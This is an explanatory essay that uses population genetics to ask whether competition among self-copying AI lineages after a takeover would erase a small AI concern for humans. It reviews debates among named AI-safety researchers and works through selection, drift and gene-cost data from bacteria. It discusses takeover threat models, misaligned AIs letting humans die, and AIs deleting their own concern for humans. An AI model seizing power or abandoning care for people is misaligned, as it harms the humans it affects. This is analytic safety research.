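# How Strongly Competition Would Select Against a Small AI Concern for Humans

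## The claim that the pressure is trivial, and the case against it

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much of the writing on AI risk deals with the possibility that misaligned systems will take power from humans. A smaller literature, a good deal of it in forum posts and comment threads, is about what would happen to humans afterwards. They might survive because some of the AIs care about them a little. Such an AI would want nearly all resources for its own purposes but would give up a small share so that people could go on living. If many AIs compete, those that give up nothing can put more into growth, so they should do slightly better and might eventually crowd out the ones that care. The question is whether competition would remove the concern for humans or whether the disadvantage is too small to matter.

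Suppose an AI owns a billion factories and gives up the output of one of them to keep humans alive and reasonably well. A rival with a billion factories and no interest in humans uses all of them to build more. After one round of building, the rival is ahead by about one part in a billion, and after a thousand rounds by about one part in a million. Whether the lead ever matters depends on the number of rounds, the number of rivals, and whether keeping humans alive takes one factory in a billion or one in ten.

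An otherwise misaligned AI may still be willing to spend a small amount of resources on keeping humans alive and well. This willingness is its *residual concern*. An AI that has it is a *carer*, and one that lacks it is a *non-carer*. Because AIs can copy themselves and build successors, competition over time is between *lineages*, each made up of an AI and the copies and successors that inherit its goals. A *generation* is one round of copying or replacement in which lineages can gain or lose share. It might take minutes in a data centre or centuries between stars.

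### Why expect selection among AIs at all

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case that natural selection will act on AIs. He argued that it needs only the three conditions set out by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, none of them specific to biology: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects AIs to meet all three, because they will differ in their goals and abilities, developers (or other AIs) will build new systems by copying and modifying old ones, and some designs will spread more than others. The effect of selection depends on how many generations pass, and AIs could go through several in a few minutes. Hendrycks expects the result to be AIs that behave selfishly, whatever their motives. He thinks the mechanisms that make animals help one another would not lead AIs to help humans, because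 reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer in return, and kin selection (helping relatives because they carry the same genes) works only between relatives.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and those who kill or sterilise aggressive dogs end up with meek ones. Developers, customers and regulators have similar control over AI systems, and as long as they do, domestication is the better comparison. Selection is also somewhat weaker when companies borrow freely from one another, because lines of descent become tangled. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources,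 the outcome could be as bad as he fears.

After a takeover, humans are no longer the breeders, so the domestication argument loses its main support. Boudry and Friederich also argue that superintelligent AIs would plan their own evolution rather than submit to a blind process. This is plausible, since a carer with foresight could make sure that every successor inherits its concern. But its planning would not cover what its rivals build. If non-carers grow faster, the carers' share falls even when every successor on both sides is exactly as its maker designed it. To prevent this, the competing AIs would have to reach an agreement, or one of them would have to dominate the rest.

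There is a reasonable argument that selection would act on AIs after a takeover and push against spending on humans, but how strongly it would push is a separate question. The frightening examples all involve selection far stronger than a handicap of one part in a billion would produce. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) mentions antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which keep multiplying while a drug kills their neighbours. Hendrycks describes lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals, so that a lion with a gene for sparing all cubs would leave far fewer of his own.

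### Trivial pressure, or erosion

In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a handicap can be ignored, in a comment on a post by Nate Soares. He was disputing the idea that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms. He defined kindness as the share of its resources an agent would allocate to helping weaker agents get what they want, and he considered shares as small as a trillionth. He wrote that the selection pressure against kindness at that level is "~trivial", and that the levels are too small for selection to act on them directly in any meaningful way. If so, whether an AI ends up slightly kind depends on quirks in how its mind forms, and arguments from selection cannot settle it. Christiano thought messy minds were more likely to be kind, since a mind with many loosely related wants has many chances to include kindness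 among them. He also relied on the fact that humans show some kindness to weaker creatures.

The comment contains no calculation of the pressure. A handicap of one part in a trillion is negligible over ten generations, but it might be decisive over ten trillion. Christiano conceded something close to this when he agreed that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a significant liability will eventually stop being kind. He and his critics therefore agree on the direction of the effect.

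Eli Tyre made the opposing case in 2024, in an answer to a LessWrong question about the best arguments for and against AIs being slightly "nice". He expects an explosion of AI systems, many built by other AIs, that differ in how much they care about humans and how cautiously they create successors. The systems that are better at seizing resources, and more inclined to build successors that share this ability, will proliferate. After many generations, the AIs' collective values will be those that were fittest early on, and those values will shape everything afterwards. Tyre thinks tiny amounts of caring are especially likely to erode in this competition. For such caring to save humanity, some early AIs must have it, and the AIs must learn to coordinate well enough to end the competition before many generations have passed.

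Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to avoid racing until everyone has wasted the common resources, because that outcome is stupid and clever agents should find ways round it, such as checking one another's code or merging their goals. He worries about how much selection happens before they learn. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* develops the same worry on deliberately generous assumptions, in which the early AIs are somewhat nice, defensive technology holds, and an agreement protects the Earth. Peace lasts while there are untapped resources for everyone. Then the solar system runs out of them, and the lineages that grab resources hold more than those that do not. A one-year delay in reaching an agreement could amount to hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time for the AIs. The essay offers this as a moderately confident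 guess. It also describes how a concern could be lost without its holders being defeated by a rival. AIs may go on caring about something without caring *that* they care, in which case they will not mind if their successors care less, and will not give anything up to join a coalition that would preserve the concern.

Tyre's remark about slivers seems at odds with the arithmetic. If competition removes traits because they use up resources, the smallest concerns should last longest, since they use the least. But small concerns can also be lost through chance, careless copying, or an AI reviewing its own goals and deleting one it no longer sees the point of. Another answer in the same discussion predicted that AIs would modify themselves in this way to stop wasting resources. One participant suggested that coordination could leave *less* kindness in the world, because without it some agents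 would probably keep small vestigial values that nobody had got round to removing.

Competition also doesn't have to end with one ruthless type. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) gives the example of plankton, which live under permanent scarcity in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the rest. The example shows that several ways of making a living can coexist. But a small concern for humans uses resources, and the example doesn't show that lineages with that concern would hold their ground against otherwise identical lineages without it.

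Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offered such a reason in reply to Tyre. He argued that any agent that mostly cares about long-run power can take whatever actions the competition demands as a means to that power, and should do as well as any other agent, even if it also cares a little about humans for their own sake. This is a version of the strategy-stealing idea, in which an agent with any goals can copy the most competitive behaviour now and pursue its own ends later. Tyre had allowed for this in his original answer, and in a later comment he described patience and well-adapted values as substitutes, so an AI with either can compete. He suspects that the earliest systems will be about as short-sighted and incoherent as humans, so that selection will at first act mainly on their values. On this view, the fewer generations that pass before AIs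 become patient planners, the less their concern for humans erodes.

A different commenter objected that long-term planners often die out in Darwinian settings because short-run survival comes first. Greenblatt answered that a system able to follow this argument could look after its short-run survival too. He also clarified that he had meant only that selection would not weed out systems that mostly care about long-run power, and that he had no strong view on whether other kinds would persist. He granted that if evolutionary pressure continued forever, every surviving system would have to *act* much like one that cares only about long-run power.

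An AI that cares about humans but acts just like one that doesn't uses no resources to help them. Strategy-stealing preserves the concern by postponing that help, but people who need food and a tolerable climate this decade cannot wait until the competition is over. Humans could die even if the concern survived intact in every lineage that began with it.

Greenblatt himself raised a related difficulty. In an all-out race with no coordination, industry might heat the Earth so much that keeping humans alive would require building huge shelters while the oceans boiled. A millionth or a billionth of an AI's resources, if that was all it was willing to use, might then not be enough. He was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before things went that far.

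Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Greenblatt wrote in 2025, gives a much lower estimate of what AIs would usually lose by sparing humans. Doing so would probably slow their industrial expansion by less than a month, and the delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually reach. In a race, that could still be too much to accept, because a loss that is tiny as a share of everything the AIs will ever own may be large compared with what a rival gains in the same month. Greenblatt guessed that there was about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare humans, and around a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so these percentages are rough.

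### Slight caring and slight spending

A commenter under those notes disputed the usual assumption that an AI which cares slightly about humans will spend a slight share of its resources on them. Suppose that preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy the AI could otherwise have colonised. That galaxy may be only a billionth of what the AI can reach, but it still contains a hundred billion stars, and the AI might well prefer those stars to the Earth. In the commenter's analogy, someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents fills the pantry with peaches rather than devoting 1% of it to apples.

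The disagreement is over how value grows with spending. Let *R* be the AI's resources, *h* the part it spends on humans, and *w* the small weight it puts on them. If value is proportional to spending, the AI maximises *w·h* + (1 − *w*)·(*R* − *h*). With *w* below one half, it gains from every unit it moves away from humans, so the best *h* is zero. If each further unit adds less value than the one before, the AI might instead maximise *w*·ln *h* + (1 − *w*)·ln(*R* − *h*). The best *h* is then *wR*, so a weight of a billionth gives humans a billionth of the resources. The commenter complained that people assume something like the logarithmic case without saying so. He added that even a slight preference that showed up when one asked the AI directly could vanish over a long plan, since every step gives the AI another chance to switch to what it wants more.

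Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however rich one turns out to be. He agreed that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would spend nothing, since it has no reason to favour the creatures that happened to be using the matter first. But he doubted that advanced minds must be like that, and thought that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics attributed this to scope insensitivity, a human tendency to respond weakly to how large a quantity is. They thought a superintelligence was unlikely to have this trait because it would damage the AI's abilities elsewhere. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about what such AIs would prefer.

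Competition selects against a concern for humans only to the extent that the AI spends resources on it. A concern that never leads to any spending faces no selection, but it does humans no good. An AI that spends a fixed amount and no more is at a large disadvantage while it is poor and almost none once it is rich. The steady handicap in the factory example applies to an AI that spends a fixed share of its resources in every generation, and Greenblatt had that kind of concern in mind.

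Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that an AI would have a useful concern for humans in the first place. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* calls caring about humans in the right way a narrow target. They argue that even a preference worth a billionth of the universe would probably be distorted by the AI's other preferences, or disappear once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself. If a useful concern does exist, the dispute between Christiano and Tyre remains. They disagree about quantities, but neither estimated how much the concern would disadvantage an AI in each generation or how many generations there would be.

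## How to test whether a small cost matters

Population geneticists have a standard way to work out whether a slightly wasteful trait can last. It uses the trait's disadvantage per generation, the number of generations, and the number of competitors whose fates are independent of one another. The arithmetic doesn't depend on DNA, so it applies to any lineages that copy themselves and pass on their goals.

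Biologists express the disadvantage as a *selection coefficient*, *s*, the fraction by which a trait lowers its bearer's growth per generation relative to rivals without it. *Population genetics* (2024), a set of lecture notes for physicists, illustrates it with two kinds of beetle. Purple beetles leave three offspring for every two that pink beetles leave, so the pink beetles' *s* is one third. If the two kinds start out equally common, there are two pink beetles for every three purple ones after one generation, and four for every nine after two. The calculation uses only the ratio between the two kinds, so it works the same way whether the population is growing or shrinking.

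### The time test

Take the odds of carers to non-carers, meaning the resources that carers hold divided by the resources that non-carers hold. Each generation multiplies these odds by 1 − *s*, which for a small *s* is almost exactly e^(−*s*). After *t* generations the odds have shrunk by a factor of e^(−*st*). On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, so a microbiologist can mix two strains of bacteria, count them at intervals and read *s* off the slope. Rearranging the formula, as LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* does, gives the waiting time:

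*t* ≈ (1/*s*) × ln(starting odds ÷ final odds)

If carers begin with 99% of the resources and end with 1%, the ratio of their share to everyone else's falls from 99 to 1/99. That is a factor of 9,801, whose natural logarithm is about 9.2, so the fall takes about 9.2/*s* generations.

| Cost per generation (*s*) | Generations for carers to fall from 50% to 49% | Generations for carers to fall from 99% to 1% |
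|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 920 |
| 10⁻⁶ (a millionth) | 40,000 | 9 million |
| 10⁻⁹ (a billionth) | 40 million | 9 billion |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (about the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth) | 89 million | 20 billion |
| 10⁻¹² (a trillionth, the smallest share Christiano considered) | 40 billion | 9 trillion |

The starting share matters much less than *s*. If carers began with 99.9999% of the resources, their fall to 1% would take about twice as long as it does from 99%. A tenfold error in *s* changes that time tenfold. A rough check is to multiply *s* by the number of generations, *T*. When the product is far below 1, carers keep almost exactly the share they started with. For the AI that gives up one factory in a billion, *sT* is about a millionth after a thousand generations.

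The growth a lineage loses by caring for humans may also change from one generation to the next. The logarithms of the losses add up, so one generation with a large loss can outweigh a very long run of generations with tiny ones. A lineage that ends a single bad generation at half the size it would otherwise have reached falls as far behind as it would in about 690 million generations of losing a billionth each. Averages can mislead for the same reason. In an example from the LibreTexts chapter, one type doubles in dry years and grows 1.16-fold in wet ones, while its rival grows 1.57-fold every year. The variable type has the higher average, 1.58, but over one dry year and one wet year it grows 2.32-fold against the rival's 2.46-fold, so the rival takes over. This matters in Greenblatt's case of an industry that heats the Earth until humans need huge shelters. Keeping people alive could go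 from using almost none of a lineage's resources to using a large share within a few generations, and those generations might account for most of what the lineage loses relative to its rivals.

### From a share of resources to a selection coefficient

Christiano, Tyre and Greenblatt argued about how much an AI would spend on humans, but the time test uses a disadvantage per generation, *s*. Converting one to the other depends on how much lineages grow in a generation. Suppose non-carers reinvest everything they produce and a carer reinvests everything except a share *c*. The carer's growth rate is then lower by the fraction *c*. If a rival grows by a factor of *R* in one generation, the carer grows by *R*^(1 − *c*) in the same time. The carer's odds against the rival are therefore multiplied by *R*^(−*c*), so *s* is *c* × ln *R*. This is 0.69*c* if a generation is a doubling, and *c* if it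 is an e-folding (growth by a factor of about 2.72).

Biologists used a similar rule for decades without proving it. In a paper on "selfish DNA", Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick mentioned in passing that a useless gene's disadvantage should equal its share of the organism's energy budget, and later researchers applied this to yeast and bacteria. *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation between metabolic costs* (Ilker and Hinczewski, 2018) derives the relation from a general model of growth. An organism in the model divides its energy between upkeep and new tissue, so an extra cost leaves less for new tissue and the organism takes longer to reach the size at which it reproduces. The derivation gives the same factor of ln *R*, where *R* is the number of offspring. The share of the energy budget came within 15% of the exact growth penalty for single-celled organisms and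 within 50% for the larger species considered. Errors of that size hardly matter when estimates of the cost itself differ by a factor of a thousand.

Because of the factor ln *R*, the result does not depend on how one divides a period of growth into generations. The fall in the carers' share from 99% to 1% takes 9.2/*c* e-foldings, or about 13.3/*c* doublings. A lineage that grows a trillionfold goes through only about 28 e-foldings. Over that much growth, a carer that spent a billionth of its resources on humans would end up about 28 billionths smaller than its rival. One that spent 1% would end up about 24% smaller, and one that spent 10% about 94% smaller.

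Once there is nothing left to expand into, competition can continue through replacement, which, unlike growth, has no obvious end. Lineages rebuild equipment as it wears out, and each might win a share of the next round in proportion to what it invests. A carer that holds back a share *c* would then lose a fraction *c* per full round, so *s* again equals *c*.

The rule assumes that an AI that cares about humans spends a constant share of its output on them. If an AI starts with a thousand factories and instead always devotes the output of only one to humans, it ends up only one thousandth smaller than its rival, however long the growth lasts.

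The rule also assumes that whatever humans receive would otherwise have gone into growth. If a shortage of chips limits an AI's expansion, giving humans food and sunlight may slow its growth less than the energy use suggests. Ilker and Hinczewski divide *s* into a baseline part, which comes from energy use, and an adaptive part, which covers every other effect of the trait on growth. Keeping the Earth's surface and atmosphere fit for people might delay industry far more than the energy people use would. But AIs that care about humans might prefer to deal with one another, which would offset some of the lost growth.

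Winner-take-all races are another exception. If two AIs were otherwise identical, the one that cared about humans would lose the whole prize even if caring slowed it by only a billionth. If their speeds also differed for other reasons, as they almost certainly would, that slowdown would change the result only in a near tie.

### The chance test

When there are few competitors, luck can change a trait's share of the population more than a small cost does. Biologists call change through chance alone *drift*. The usual model of it, the Wright–Fisher model, keeps the population at *N* members. Each member of the next generation is a copy of a randomly chosen member of the current one, so some members are copied several times and others not at all. A trait with share *p* typically moves by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) in one generation. Starting from 50%, that is about 16 percentage points in a population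 of ten and a twentieth of a point in a population of a million. *Population genetics* reports simulations with two equally good variants. In populations of ten, one variant had always taken over by the end of the run. In populations of 100 this happened in some runs, and in larger populations it happened in none.

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out what happens when selection and drift act together. Consider lineages that copy themselves without mixing. On average a cost of *s* lowers the carers' share by *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) per generation, and drift adds random movement with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Both are greatest when the two types are equally common, and both shrink in the same proportion as either type becomes rare. The balance between them therefore stays the same at every share, and Kimura's general solution reduces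 to a simple expression for the chance that carers eventually take over completely:

(e^(2*Nsp*) − 1) ÷ (e^(2*Ns*) − 1)

Other sources often have a 4 in place of each 2. The 4 applies to organisms that carry two copies of each gene (Barton 2016). Authors also define *s* differently, which can change the number again, according to a University of Utah lecture. Kimura pointed out that his general result also holds for organisms that reproduce asexually, and AIs that copy themselves are closer to those.

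For carers who begin with half of the population, the expression simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*Ns*)). With a cost of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the results are:

| Independent competitors (*N*) | *Ns* | Chance that carers take over from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.00045 | 0.4999 |
| 220 million | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| 2.2 billion | 1 | 0.27 |
| 22 billion | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 1 trillion | 450 | about 10⁻¹⁹⁵ |

With a million competitors, carers have practically the same even chance as if their concern put them at no disadvantage. With a trillion, they have almost no chance. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, a paper on bacteria that live inside other organisms, gives the usual rule that selection determines a trait's fate when *Ns* is far above 10, and chance determines it when *Ns* is far below 1. Traits far below 1 are called *effectively neutral*. The geneticist Tomoko Ohta drew attention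 to the range in between, where both selection and chance matter, and called such traits nearly neutral.

The product *Ns* is roughly the ratio of two times. Drift takes on the order of *N* generations to spread one type through the whole population, while selection takes on the order of 1/*s* generations to change a trait's share appreciably. Frozen Evolution's *Effective size of the population* credits Kimura with the figure of 4*N* generations, on average, for a new neutral gene that takes over a sexual species. With only one copy of each gene, the figure is 2*N*. If *N* is much smaller than 1/*s*, one type takes over by drift before selection has had much effect.

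Kimura's probability describes the eventual outcome but not how long it takes. With the trillion competitors in the table, the carers are practically certain to lose, but at a cost of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ they need about 10 billion generations to fall from half to 1%, and about 60 billion to disappear. With a million competitors, drift would eliminate one side or the other within a few million generations. If the competition lasted only a thousand generations, carers would still hold about half in both cases, within a few percentage points. For selection to eliminate the concern, *Ns* and *sT* must both be large, where *T* is the number of generations.

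### Counting competitors

The *N* in these formulas is the *effective population size*, the number of independently competing lineages that would show the same amount of drift as the real population. It is usually far smaller than the actual number of individuals, and in vertebrates it is typically around ten thousand.

Suppose someone runs a thousand AI agents from one trained model. They all have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and therefore the same goals. When a better model appears, the owner can replace all thousand at once, so for the purposes of drift they are roughly one lineage. If a thousand agents come from only ten models, half of which have a concern for humans, the share of agents with that concern typically changes by 16 percentage points in a generation. With a thousand separate lineages, it would change by less than two. The count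 is rough because copies can diverge. If each agent retrains itself and its successors inherit the differences, one lineage gradually becomes many.

Unequal size also lowers the effective number of lineages, which is commonly calculated by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared resource shares. If one lineage controls 90% of the resources and a hundred others share the rest, the 101 lineages are equivalent to about 1.2 lineages of equal size. The concern's survival then depends almost entirely on whether the largest lineage has it.

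The number of lineages can be especially small at the beginning. *Population genetics* describes founder effects, in which a new population descends entirely from a few randomly selected pioneers. If 10% of AI lineages care about humans, and five lineages chosen at random survive the takeover, there is a 59% chance that none of the five cares about humans. With a hundred survivors, that chance is below one in 30,000.

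At a cost of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, *Ns* reaches 1 only with more than two billion independent lineages. AIs descended from a handful of models seem unlikely to reach that number early on, even with trillions of copies running. At a cost of 1%, *Ns* is 1 with a hundred lineages and 10 with a thousand.

### Neutral does not mean safe

When *N* is small, selection has little effect on the concern, but chance can still eliminate it. A neutral trait takes over with a probability equal to its starting share, so the concern disappears half of the time if half of the lineages care about humans, and 99% of the time if 1% do. Drift does not change the expected share, but humans would get only one outcome, not the average.

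A neutral trait can also disappear gradually. Let *u* be the chance, per generation, that a carer's successor lacks the concern because of a copying error, a careless redesign or a deliberate edit. If nothing restores the concern, the share of lineages that still have it falls as e^(−*ut*) over *t* generations. *Population genetics* gives a typical mutation rate for a human gene of about one in a million per generation, so mutation alone would take around a million generations to change the population. At the same rate, AI lineages would lose the concern about 2,000 times faster than a cost of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ could remove it. If the rate were one in a thousand, nearly two thirds of the carers would be gone after a thousand generations.

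Having more lineages does not prevent a neutral concern for humans from being lost by chance. Suppose all *N* lineages have the concern and each loses it with probability *u* per generation. About *Nu* lineages then lose it each generation, and each of these has a 1/*N* chance of eventually displacing all the others. The product is *u*, whatever *N* is, so indifference replaces concern at the same average rate among ten lineages as among ten billion. Kimura tested this prediction for neutral genes by comparing the proteins of different vertebrates and found evidence that supported it.

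Abilities that help a lineage compete are partly protected from this kind of gradual damage, because copies that still have an ability replace lineages that lose it. A concern for humans brings no such advantage, so competition would not remove lineages that have lost it.

Lineages that acquire the concern would offset some of those that lose it. If carers lose the concern at rate *u* and non-carers acquire it at rate *v*, and its cost is negligible, the share of carers settles at *v* ÷ (*u* + *v*). If loss is ten times as common as gain, about 9% of lineages end up with the concern. Soares and Yudkowsky's view that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target suggests that gains would be much rarer than that, since random changes would produce such a concern less often than they would destroy it. However, even rare gains can matter when the cost is very small. If nothing else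 removed the concern, a cost of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would not reduce the share of carers as long as more than 4.5 non-carers in ten billion acquired it in each generation.

Both rates are guesses for AIs. Software copies exactly, so ordinary copying errors could be extremely rare. The risk probably comes from redesign, when an AI trains a new system instead of copying itself and the new system's goals turn out slightly different.

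### A trait travels with its lineage

So far, carers and non-carers have differed only in the concern itself. Real lineages would differ in many ways, and some of the differences would be far larger than a billionth. If AIs copy themselves whole, the concern spreads or declines with its lineage. Biologists call this hitchhiking when a gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

Suppose one lineage has a 1% advantage in capability and spends a billionth of its resources on humans. The advantage is ten million times the size of the cost. Starting with 1% of all resources, the lineage reaches 99% in about 920 generations, and over that time the cost lowers the ratio of its resources to everyone else's by about one part in a million. If a lineage that cares nothing for humans has the 1% advantage instead, the lineages that care disappear just as fast, because they are less capable and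 not because they spend on humans. When concern and capability are unrelated, the chance that the winner cares about humans is roughly the share of serious contenders that do. The concern then behaves like a neutral trait, even with very many competitors.

A concern for humans may be linked to capability, and even a weak link would matter more than the resources used on the concern. If the training that leaves the concern in place also makes a system 0.1% less capable, the share of systems with the concern would fall from 99% to 1% in about 9,200 generations, a million times faster than if the disadvantage were a billionth. If the training instead made systems 0.1% more capable, the concern would spread just as quickly. Tyre expects selection among the earliest systems to act mainly on their values, and by this arithmetic it would depend mostly on which values happened to come with the most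 capable systems.

Kimura's 1962 paper also covers luck that affects every bearer of a trait at once. If all carers descend from one family of models, a shortage of the chips those models run on hurts them all, and adding more carer lineages does not average this out. Kimura found that if a type's average advantage is less than half the variance of its fluctuations, the favoured type can lose even in an unlimited population. In his example, the average advantage is a tenth of the variance, and a favoured type that starts at 1% takes over about 3% of the time. Suppose the carers' growth relative to the non-carers' varies by about 1% from one generation to the next. The variance is then one in ten thousand, or 100,000 times a cost of a billionth. Carers who started with half of everything would have an almost even chance, whatever the number of competitors. The tiny probability in the table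 for a trillion competitors therefore applies only if the competitors' fortunes are independent.

Hitchhiking depends on lineages staying separate. Boudry and Friederich observe that companies borrow freely from one another, which suggests that an AI could adopt a rival's improvement without also adopting the rival's goals. Everyone would then soon have the 1% advantage, and the billionth spent on humans would be one of the few differences left. Selection seems to remove small defects better in sexual species, where genes mix in every generation. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* found a significantly higher proportion of slightly harmful genetic variants in asexual species than in sexual ones. Selection would probably act more effectively against a small concern for humans among AIs that exchanged improvements freely than among AIs that kept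 them to themselves, although a disadvantage of a billionth would still need billions of generations to have much effect.

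## Cheap genes and unused abilities in bacteria

Biologists have applied both tests to genes, and can compare the results with what evolution did. A gene is a fair stand-in for a residual concern because it uses a small share of its bearer's resources in every generation, descendants inherit it, and a lineage that loses it can use those resources to grow. Bacteria are especially useful because researchers can keep them for tens of thousands of generations and see which genes disappear.

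### The price of a gene

Cells power almost everything they do with ATP, a small molecule that carries energy. Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, estimated the share of a cell's lifetime ATP use that goes to a single gene. The cell uses ATP to copy the gene's DNA before it divides, to copy the gene into RNA, and to build protein from the RNA. Multiplying the gene's share by 0.69, the factor for one doubling, gives the selection coefficient. If this is far below the limit set by drift, about 1/*N*, the gene is effectively neutral.

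*The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a draft textbook chapter that builds on this work, estimates that building a cell the size of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, takes about 30 billion ATP, and that copying one extra letter of DNA takes about 100. A useless letter therefore uses about three billionths of the energy needed to build the cell, and a useless stretch of 1,000 letters uses about three millionths. Free-living bacteria typically have an effective population size of about 100 million, so selection can act on disadvantages as small as about one in 100 million. That is enough to remove a useless insertion of only ten letters.

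Larger cells use more energy for each letter of DNA, partly because they wrap their DNA around proteins that take more energy to make than the DNA itself. But their total energy use grows much faster with size, so each letter takes a smaller share of it. Larger organisms also tend to have smaller effective populations, so a disadvantage must be larger for selection to overcome genetic drift.

| | Bacterium | Yeast-sized cell | Animal cell |
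|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget spent on 1,000 extra letters | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Typical effective population size (*N*) | 10⁸ | 10⁶ to 10⁸ | 10⁴ to 10⁶ |
| Limit set by drift (about 1/*N*) | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ |

The energy a bacterium uses to carry a useless stretch of DNA puts it at a disadvantage about 300 times larger than the smallest one selection can reliably act on. In an animal, the disadvantage from the same stretch is at least 100 times too small, so selection cannot reliably remove even 100,000 useless letters to save energy.

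Most of the energy a working gene uses goes into making its protein. An average *E. coli* gene takes about 30 million ATP in protein and only about 100,000 in DNA. According to *The Costs of Cellular Features*, this energy use gives almost all *E. coli* genes a selection coefficient between a millionth and a thousandth, at least 100 times above the limit. If one of them stopped being useful, selection would strongly favour cells that had lost it. In larger organisms, many genes have a coefficient below a millionth, and for some it is only about a billionth. For most genes in yeast, a nematode worm and a small flowering plant, the energy used for DNA and RNA together gives a coefficient near or below the limit, and only the protein raises the total above it. Lynch and Marinov conclude that selection can usually act on the energy a gene uses in bacteria, but not in larger-celled organisms where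 drift is strong.

The genomes fit this conclusion. DNA between genes usually makes up less than 5% of a bacterial genome, while in animals and plants the parts that code for protein often make up less than 5%. But the energy argument may not fully explain this difference, because extra DNA also gives harmful mutations more places to occur, and selection acts on that disadvantage more effectively in large populations too.

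Amino acids, the building blocks of protein, allow a narrower test of whether selection acts on small energy savings. Making one takes between about 12 and 71 ATP, depending on the amino acid. Swapping the one that takes the most for the one that takes the least, at a single position, saves about a thousand times more energy in a protein that a bacterium makes in 10,000 copies than in one that it makes in ten. If selection can act on such differences, bacteria should use amino acids that take less energy to make in their most abundant proteins. In *E. coli* and another bacterium, the average energy used per amino acid does fall by nearly 10% as production rises. The corresponding difference is about 1% in yeast and 3% in the flour beetle. The difference is largest in bacteria, as expected, but it should be larger in yeast than in the beetle, because yeast probably has the larger effective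 population.

Other biologists dispute the energy figures. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* objects that Lynch and Marinov counted 23.5 ATP for every amino acid, however the cell obtained it, which is at least 84 times what *E. coli* actually uses to make one. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, calculates that on Lynch's figures the bacterium would need about 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose, which is physically impossible. The dispute is mainly about whether complex cells could have evolved without mitochondria, the structures that produce most of their ATP, and it has less effect on the conclusion about bacteria. Dividing the energy each *E. coli* gene requires by 84 would bring the least demanding genes down to about the limit set by drift and leave the others above it.

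Selection can also take a very long time to remove a disadvantage that is above the limit. Ten useless letters give a bacterium a disadvantage of about two in 100 million. Cells with the extra letters would need about 440 million generations to fall from 99% of the population to 1%. At the pace of a standard laboratory experiment, about 6.6 generations a day, this would take around 180,000 years.

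### Different spellings of the same protein

Some of the smallest fitness effects that biologists have inferred come from differences in how genes encode the same protein. A gene specifies each amino acid with a three-letter codon. Because 61 codons specify only 20 amino acids, most amino acids have several codons. Replacing a codon with another for the same amino acid leaves the protein unchanged, but the cell may read the new codon slightly more slowly. Fast-growing bacteria use some codons much more often than others for the same amino acid, especially in the genes they use most.

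Hartl, Moriyama and Sawyer (1994), in *Selection intensity for codon bias*, estimated the disadvantage of a disfavoured spelling in one *E. coli* gene at about 7.3 billionths. They inferred it from how common different variants were in a set of DNA sequences, since selection keeps a harmful variant rarer than chance alone would. The disadvantage is too small to measure directly, because over 1,000 generations of competition between two strains that differed by this amount, the ratio of their numbers would change by about seven parts in a million.

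Even this disadvantage is about 16 times larger than the fraction of sunlight that reaches the Earth, which the last section used as an example of a small disadvantage. Hartl and colleagues also found that *Ns* for codon choice averaged about 0.5 across 118 genes in *E. coli* and a related bacterium, so chance and selection are about equally important for any one codon. The preference can still be clear across a whole genome, because the same weak selection acts on thousands of codons and the effects of chance average out.

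Fruit flies show a similar pattern. Pavinato and Hey (2026), in *Estimating the evolutionary fitness of specific synonymous codon changes*, found that 2*Ns* was below 2.07 for every possible change between codons for the same amino acid, and below 1 for 64% of them. A model that combined this weak selection with mutation and drift accurately predicted which codons the flies use, while a model with mutation alone failed. A concern for humans is a single trait, so luck would not average out over thousands of copies, and at a similar *Ns* chance could easily determine whether it persists.

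How much a spelling slows growth also depends heavily on the gene. Brandis and Hughes (2016), in *The Selective Advantage of Synonymous Codon Usage Bias in Salmonella*, changed the spelling of the gene for the bacterium's most abundant protein, which makes up about 9% of its protein mass. They built 18 versions, most with 12 to 25 altered codons, and grew each in competition with the original. The altered strains grew between 0.04% and 0.72% more slowly per generation, or between 2 and 42 parts in 100,000 for each codon. That is roughly 3,000 to 60,000 times the estimate from the *E. coli* gene. The methods differ, but much of the gap is probably because the cell reads this gene so often.

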